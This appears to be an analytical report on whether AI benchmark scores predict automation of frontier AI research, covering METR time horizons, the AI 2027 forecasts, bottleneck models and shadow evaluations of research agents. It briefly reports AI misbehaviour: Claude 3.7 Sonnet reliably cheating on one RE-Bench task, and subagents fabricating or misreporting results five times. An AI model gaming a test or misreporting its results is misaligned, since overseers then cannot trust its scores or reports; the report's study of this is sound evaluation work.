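Flaws in a test can also raise scores. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven RE-Bench environments for this reason. In one, agents had to predict the settings for a large training run and could succeed by luck, and in the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated when asked to build a language model without division or exponentiation. So impossible tasks are a reason to check a test's contents, but they don't show that its scores are too low overall.

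Outside evaluators often test only public models, while laboratories have stronger internal ones. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that internal models lead by about 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from one week to six months. This lead affects when an ability arrives more than whether a test predicts it, since the internal models' scores would need the same interpretation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that a lead in internal models is decisive. Google's public models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, which is hard to explain if better internal models were giving the other two a growing advantage.

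Finally, laboratories could reorganize research to suit agents, by dividing projects into pieces that can be tested automatically or by favouring ideas that they can try on small models. Cotra points out that agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams. More of frontier research would then resemble contained tasks, and the test scores would become more relevant.

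A laboratory could neglect important work in favor of work it can measure. An improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one, and most of the agents that Lyu and colleagues tested did worse when they could use small runs to guide their choices.

Many of these arguments are compatible. Arguments that scores are too high are mostly about whether an agent could complete a project alone, while arguments that they are too low are mostly about how much work a laboratory could get from many agents with people helping. For example, an agent might fail to finish a month-long project but still do most of the programming in it.

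### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the accompanying forecast of when AI would take over coding, a milestone they call the superhuman coder. At that point, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include running experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

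The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated this level at six months of human work on a laboratory's real tasks, but ten years on tasks like METR's, because METR's tasks have clearer feedback and weaker human baselines. Lifland's 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years, so the external validity of the tests was almost entirely a matter of judgement.

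The other method, benchmarks and gaps, breaks the difference between tests and real work into parts. It first forecasts when agents will saturate RE-Bench, meaning that further improvement becomes very difficult. Lifland and Jurkovic set this point at an average normalized score of 1.5, where METR's reference solution scores 1. About 95% of the human attempts scored lower, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected the best human to score roughly 1.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time, and it reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

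They then listed seven gaps between an agent at that level and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so agents have to cross the gaps in order. The table gives the median estimate for each gap in months, assuming AI progress continued at its 2024 rate.

| Gap | What agents must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
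| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that leading companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run in the numbers and at the speed the definition requires | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
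| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These totals are only a guide, because the forecasters gave each gap a wide range and a simulation drew values from those ranges thousands of times. The simulation also converted months of progress at the 2024 rate into calendar time. Agents crossed the later gaps faster as AI sped up research, but slower growth in computing power and staff delayed them. The simulation also subtracted a little time because laboratories' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

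Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added eight months.

### Weaknesses of the method

Of the seven gaps, the feedback gap is closest to the difference between contained tasks and research, and its size is mostly guesswork. Lifland guessed that agents would be set back 1 to 18 months if they could no longer make many attempts and keep the best. This was perhaps 5% to 50% of the full change to work that is very hard to evaluate, so Lifland multiplied the setback by 2 to 10. Lifland also expected agents to have closed 50% to 90% of the gap while learning to do long projects, and so multiplied by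 the remaining 10% to 50%. This gave a median of 6 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch's median was three times as long.

The list of gaps may also be incomplete. People are not very good at predicting which abilities a job requires, and new obstacles tend to appear once AI overcomes the old ones. The row for other gaps allows for this, but its estimates range from 3 to 14.7 months. The table also ends at a superhuman coder, which might not be able to run the whole research cycle.

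In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They also disclosed an error in how the simulation handled AI's growing contribution to research. For example, if AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the figure halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error shifted the median date by about nine months.

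It is not clear whether agents have passed even the first milestone. Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect success rate on RE-Bench doesn't settle this, because METR defines success as reaching the human experts' average score, which is much easier than averaging 1.5.

### From time horizons to a 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project has since changed the evidence it relies on. The new model it published at the end of 2025 still used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, the strongest models had nearly saturated METR's expanded suite.

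The forecasts moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which is less demanding than a superhuman coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

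By August, the group preferred another method to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses of time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend should accelerate, which makes a large difference to the forecast date.

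They kept time horizons as one of three methods, alongside AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, and each author chose how to weight them. Coding uplift, their favourite, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 for an automated coder. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

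The date depends heavily on the starting value. An Anthropic staff survey implied an uplift of 4, which brings the date forward to about September 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, pushes it back to 2030. The new method doesn't require guessing what a benchmark score means in a laboratory, but it does require knowing how much AI is already helping.

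In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

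They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, the growth in self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, and the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027.

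The last result deserves caution. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance, so the filtered forecast comes from a small group of unusual simulations in a model that had just made a poor prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extrapolate from the same few months of fast progress.

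Tadepalli argues that they gave AI too much credit. Anthropic may also have used more computing power for experiments, as a company should if its researchers can test more ideas. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, it could have raised the pace by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

Tadepalli also finds the implied labour uplift implausible. To explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI would have to make researchers about seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that the company would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates an uplift of about 1.3 from this answer, but the comparison leaves out the help researchers were already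 getting from GPT-5.2.

In Naam's data, OpenAI's and Google's agents were completing far shorter tasks than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Anthropic could be ahead of both companies, so Naam asks it to publish comparable data. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, including experts, had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, which is a reason not to dismiss early dates.

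### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Much of this disagreement is about how far a faster step speeds up the whole process. A standard formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives a first answer:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The coding now takes 6.25 hours and the other work still takes 50, for a total of 56.25 hours. The speed-up is 100/56.25, or about 1.8.

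Making coding even faster would add little. If it took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, and the speed-up would be 2. The share of the work that AI accelerates matters more. With s = 10, accelerating 40% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.6, while accelerating 80% gives 3.6. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work.

Contained tests can help estimate how much agents speed up certain kinds of engineering, but not what share of a laboratory's work they speed up, which depends on how its staff spend their time. An agent could therefore become superhuman on every contained task without making the laboratory much faster, if most of the laboratory's work were of other kinds. A modest improvement in scores could also have a large effect if it allowed agents to take over a new kind of work.

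The formula assumes that people can move the time they save on coding to other steps. This isn't always possible. In a stricter case, every step has its own fixed capacity and none can substitute for another. The pace is then that of the slowest step:

output = min(capacity of step 1, capacity of step 2, ...)

If a team can write code for ten large experiments a week and has enough processors to run ten, it will still run only ten when AI lets it write code for 80. Even better coding agents would not increase the number of experiments, because saving programmers' time does not add processors.

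Real research probably lies between these extreme cases and easier ones. Researchers can get more from the same processors by using spare time to design better experiments, find bugs before a run starts or make the training code more efficient. A laboratory can also buy more processors, though this takes time and money.

### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the overall gain from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa used a baseline that ended in 2024, before AI coding agents were common. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase.

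Kwa's calculation, which METR (2026) published in July, starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a common model in economics of how inputs combine:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 50% and assumed that AI had no effect on the other work. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times as much research output per researcher. The multiplier would be 1.9 if β were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

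In this model, extra code still helps when the amount of other work stays the same, but each additional line helps less. Kwa also considered models in which coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily. If all research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code. If they wrote eight times as much, most of the new code would add nothing.

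The result changes little between these cases. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. If the elasticity is 0.5, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding became 23 times as fast, that researchers spend 17% of their time on it, and that their output rose by a factor of 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase implies that coding became about five times as fast, that researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and that their output rose by a factor of 2.9. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do.

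This depends on new code being as valuable as old code. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has argued that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. A reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, so code quality should not have fallen that far.

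AI also tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In an early METR trial, code written with AI was about 1.8 times as long, though the estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for this reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's result to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were also useless, Kwa's result would fall to 1.5. Kwa thinks longer code can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled in the following two quarters.

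Even a reliable figure for how much AI increases researchers' productivity would not give the pace of the whole laboratory. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, an uplift of 4 would mean Anthropic is indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. Computing power for experiments would not increase in either case.

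Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.5 makes it about 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is compatible with either figure, depending on how much of the new code is useful.

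## Experiments that make tasks more like real research

Contained tasks lack many features of frontier research, such as unclear goals, scarce resources and the need for background knowledge. Evaluators can add some of these features and measure how agents' scores change. The further the scores fall, the less can be inferred about research ability from success on the original tasks. Few studies change only one feature at a time. Most compare groups of tasks, score agents' work in two ways, or time different people on the same job.

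### Messiness

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* lists 16 messiness factors, features that METR expected to be common in real work and to affect how well agents do. They include whether a task involves a novel situation, draws on a limited resource, requires real-time coordination or comes from a real-world setting. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. METR scored its tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours.

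The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest task had fewer of these features than a typical research project.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. On HCAST, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation left after METR accounted for length. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks of a certain length with three messiness factors, METR's result implies that it would succeed on about 44% of tasks of the same length with five factors, and 28% with seven.

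This line can't reliably be extended to research papers. In the example, the predicted success rate reaches zero between ten and eleven factors, near the lower end of METR's range for a paper. Success rates can't go below zero, so the line must flatten somewhere, but METR had no tasks with more than eight factors to show where. METR also compared different tasks instead of making the same task messier, so the messier tasks may have been harder for other reasons. In addition, a simple count treats every factor as equally important.

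METR's tasks differ from a laboratory's work especially in how little a mistake matters. A single error has serious consequences in very few of them, partly because including more such tasks would make it more expensive to measure how long humans take. At a laboratory, an error in a large training run could waste weeks of computing time, so an agent that succeeds half the time would be of little use for running one alone. Kwa, a main author on METR's time-horizon research, wrote in METR's January 2026 note that some work is worth automating only if agents succeed at least 98% of the time.

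With the logistic curve described earlier and a slope of b = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 98% horizon of only about ten minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because METR's tests can't measure such high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and METR's whole suite had 228. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

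### Results for the messier half

METR also split its tasks into a messier and a tidier half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's main result, since METR described the messier tasks as closer to real work. The widely shared graph instead shows a single horizon for the whole suite.

The 30% figure comes from models released by March 2025, so it doesn't show what current agents can do. It also depends on both the length and the messiness of the messier tasks. But Witkin is right that a single time horizon can hide large differences between kinds of task.

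METR's main defence is that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. If the same is true of research, messiness delays automation without preventing it. Suppose agents' time horizon on messy work is a tenth of their horizon on tidy work, and both double every seven months. The horizon on messy work then lags by log2(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. If the horizons double every four months, the lag is about 13 months.

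The rates may have diverged since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted these areas, and programs can easily check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Epoch AI did not find an acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but there was too little early data to rule one out.

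If agents' time horizon doubled every four months on tidy tasks but still doubled every seven on messy ones, a tenfold gap between the two would grow to about 24-fold in a year. METR's 2025 comparison can't show whether the gap has grown this way. It also included no tasks as messy as a research paper, so it is weak evidence about how fast agents are improving at research.

### Contractors and maintainers

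Time horizons also depend on whose working times METR uses. METR tested this effect on a small set of issues (bugs to fix or changes to make) from its own internal code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR staff who maintain the code. Agents did about as well as METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicts from the maintainers' times.

Suppose an issue takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor three hours, and an agent has a 50% horizon of three hours. With a slope of b = 1, the agent's predicted chance of success is 50% based on the contractor's time and 90% based on the maintainer's. METR's result fits the first prediction better, so its horizons seem a reasonable guide to how agents compare with newcomers.

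At a laboratory, the relevant comparison is often with people who know the code. If METR's ratios applied, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's work. But the ratios come from only a few issues in one organization's code, and maintainers should have less of an advantage on a new project that nobody knows well.

Witkin gives more reasons to think METR's human times are too long. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts by contractors. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The contractors also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

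METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks. Its time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. The same people often did several tasks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work, because most people could not expect to win the speed bonus. METR told the contractors to work as quickly as possible, and it is unclear how much the pay affected their times.

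Witkin also objects that agents' scores may be too high because models may have seen solutions in training. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 groups of tasks to METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Memorized solutions would make horizons too long even if METR had timed people perfectly.

Some of METR's choices make horizons too short. METR averages only successful attempts, so it leaves out someone who works for six hours and fails, even though the task would probably take that person more than six hours. METR also uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa says using the ordinary average would raise METR's task lengths by about 25%.

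The net effect of these errors is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

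### Whether the trend is more reliable than the horizons

In the January note, Kwa largely agrees that individual horizons are imprecise and warns against applying them to every kind of work. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job doesn't predict whether a model will succeed. Price should roughly reflect how long a job takes an engineer, so human time may be a poor measure of difficulty there, though Kwa does not know why.

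Kwa defends the long-run trend, in which horizons have doubled every six or seven months, and the forecast that they would reach a month of human work in 2030. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, the horizons will be wrong but the trend won't change. For example, if the times are four times too long, a measured rise from two hours to eight is really a rise from half an hour to two hours, which is still a fourfold improvement.

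Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't all the same. Specialists may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, because even a specialist needs a few minutes to do a simple job. Suppose METR's times are 1.5 times too long for 15-minute tasks and four times too long for eight-hour tasks. An agent that appears to have risen from 15 minutes to eight hours, a 32-fold increase, has really risen from 10 minutes to two hours, a 12-fold increase. That is about 3.6 doublings instead of five, so if the improvement took 20 months, the true doubling time would be 5.6 months instead of four.

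Kwa answers that METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors of this size have little effect on the whole trend. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take a quarter of the time METR assigned them and the shortest times are correct, the range spans two fewer doublings. A seven-month doubling time would then become about 8.2 months, which would slightly delay the month-long horizon.

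The recent trend is much less certain because it covers a smaller range of task lengths and relies more on long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update of the suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that consistent errors in these estimates could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, which could also change the doubling time.

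METR has seen errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect a trend before. When its 2025 paper applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports in public software, time horizons doubled faster than on METR's own tasks. METR attributed the difference to the test's time estimates, which it thought were too low for the easier problems.

The choice of tasks also matters. *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, replaced some tasks and corrected others. The table shows the doubling times that METR calculated before and after these changes.

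| Models included | Original suite | Updated suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the original estimates for the oldest models. The recent rates differ more. A doubling time of 109 days means horizons grow about tenfold in a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and the differences since 2023 are within the statistical uncertainty.

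Kwa's defence is therefore most useful for judging whether agents have improved steadily since 2019. It helps less in judging whether progress has recently become much faster, which matters more for forecasting AI research over the next few years. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

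### Automatic tests and human review

Agents can also pass a test without producing usable work. In a follow-up to its time-horizon research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Automatic scoring may check only that new code gives the right results, while maintainers also care whether the code is understandable to others, fits the rest of the project, and has adequate tests and documentation.

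Automatic scores therefore overstate how often agents produce finished work. But work that fails review can still save time. If a job takes a person two hours and the agent's version takes half an hour to check and repair, the agent has saved an hour and a half.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for research. Someone can add missing documentation in a few minutes, but if an agent has run the wrong experiment, people may have to start over. Reviewers may also take much longer to notice a badly chosen comparison than a bug that makes a program crash.

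### Tests of judgement in 2026

In 2026, METR began to report more evidence on how agents choose what to do when the task doesn't specify it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that none of the public models METR tested had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted detailed instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritize.

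A contained task would normally have fixed both of those choices in advance, so its score couldn't have revealed the weakness. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also acknowledged that its tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so the evidence against full automation came partly from general trends and from information that Anthropic supplied.

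In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to learn whether AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. One task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of the NanoGPT contest and has a precise goal. Another uses a collection of rated conceptual arguments to test a kind of judgement that researchers use when they have no experiment to settle a question.

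Later evaluations showed the same contrast between contained tasks and whole research projects. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, based mainly on the model's NanoGPT result and information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR made these judgements with limited access to the models, and Anthropic could review and edit its summaries of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text.

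In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on METR's longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

A longer task isn't necessarily messier or much more like research. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them separately. The steps in its long tasks are supposed to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. Such a task tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has tried, but the task can still have a clear goal and an automatic score.

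### Designing an evaluation

In METR's evaluation-design task, models had to propose new tests of AI. The task has no automatic score, and METR's researchers scored the proposals. They design such tests in their own work, so they know what a good proposal looks like. Designing tests is also part of frontier research. It requires deciding which ability matters, finding a task that depends on it, and preventing models from scoring well without using that ability.

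METR's staff judged none of the proposals useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements seem to conflict, and the summary doesn't define the bar. Most likely, a proposal can reach the bar without being an evaluation that METR would want to use. For example, it could be competent but too similar to existing tests or too expensive to run.

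A count of useful proposals can also hide a lot of progress. If researchers scored proposals from 0 to 10 and used only those that scored at least 8, the models' best proposals could rise from 2 to 7 in a year while the number of useful ones stayed at zero. The next improvement could then produce several useful proposals at once. So although METR's results are good evidence that the models it tested could not yet replace its staff at this job, they are weak evidence that models are improving slowly.

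Forecasting when models will succeed would be just as hard. A time horizon is measured in hours, so evaluators can calculate how fast it doubles. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" have no such unit, and the distance between them could be small or large. Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, probably from the collection that METR had used with Opus 5.5. Judging an argument is hard, but once people have rated a set of arguments, a program can easily compare a model's ratings with theirs. This comparison measures agreement with the raters, which is not necessarily good judgement.

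Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. Kapoor helped develop shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. METR's judgement tasks are smaller than a whole paper, which makes it easier to see which decision an agent got wrong, but they leave out how one poor decision affects everything after it.

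### Long experiments with a fixed score

Other experiments give agents much more freedom but keep an automatic score. In Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong experiment, published in 2026, several agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, how to train a stronger model using only supervision from a weaker one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

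The difficulty is that the weaker model makes mistakes, and the stronger model may learn to copy them. A common way to measure success in this field is to calculate how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes:

share of gap closed = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model reaches 90% when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when it trains on the weak model's answers, the method has closed half the gap. A better method would help the strong model use what it already knows to avoid copying the weak model's mistakes.

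This is a real research problem that agents can approach in many ways. Kirgis and colleagues class the experiment as long but verifiable, because a program scores the trained model's performance, and they note that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. The result is evidence that agents can make progress on research problems when they have a reliable measure of success, and that automatic scoring doesn't necessarily restrict them to routine engineering.

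The score alone doesn't show how widely the agents' methods apply. Agents that can test many ideas on the same data may find one that suits that data particularly well, or one that scored well by chance. A laboratory would benefit from the agents' best methods mainly if they also worked on other kinds of data and in training its production models.

Researchers can test whether the agents' best method works beyond the original experiment by applying it, without further adjustment, to data the agents never saw. They could compare it with the best human method under the same conditions, then repeat the comparison with a much larger model. If the agents' advantage survived, the contained experiment would have produced something a laboratory could use, but if it disappeared, the original score would have overstated how much the agents had contributed to frontier research.

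Some automated systems include part of this check. In AIDE2, a system from Weco, agents improve the tools and instructions of another automated research system. Kirgis and colleagues explain that AIDE2 tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. This guards against improvements that work on only one problem. But if the system uses the same benchmarks to choose between many changes, it is partly optimizing for those benchmarks. Measuring how well the final version works on new problems would require another set of problems that weren't used to choose it.

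## Trials of open-ended research

METR's judgement tasks measure how well agents make single decisions. To see how such decisions combine, evaluators have to let an agent pursue a question for days and then find someone who can judge the result. This is expensive, so the trials are few and mostly small. Their results differ on which part of research agents are worst at.

### How a shadow evaluation works

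Kirgis and colleagues introduced shadow evaluations in August 2026. They gave AI agents the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

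The first question came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The agent had to find out whether a language model's persona, a stable pattern in how it behaves, can be split into separate traits, and whether changes to the model's weights can control each trait.

The second question came from a team that included a University of Toronto researcher and concerned TabPFN, a model that uses labelled examples from a table to make predictions about new cases without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly, and that would work without access to the correct answers.

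A program can score parts of both projects, for example by counting how often an alarm is right. But the agent had to decide which data to test the alarm on, which other methods to compare it with, and what result would be worth publishing.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. The agents could delegate work to subagents and check their remaining time and money. They could also get reviews of their drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

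### Finished engineering, rejected papers

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. The agents, which score highly on contained tasks, therefore also did well on the part of the project that most resembles those tasks.

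The agents also started well. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent made a minor discovery that interested its reviewer. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

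### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so the count could rise even if little else about the model's behaviour had changed. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's own experience, these particular signals don't work, so the agent's experimental results may well have been right even though its conclusion did not follow from them.

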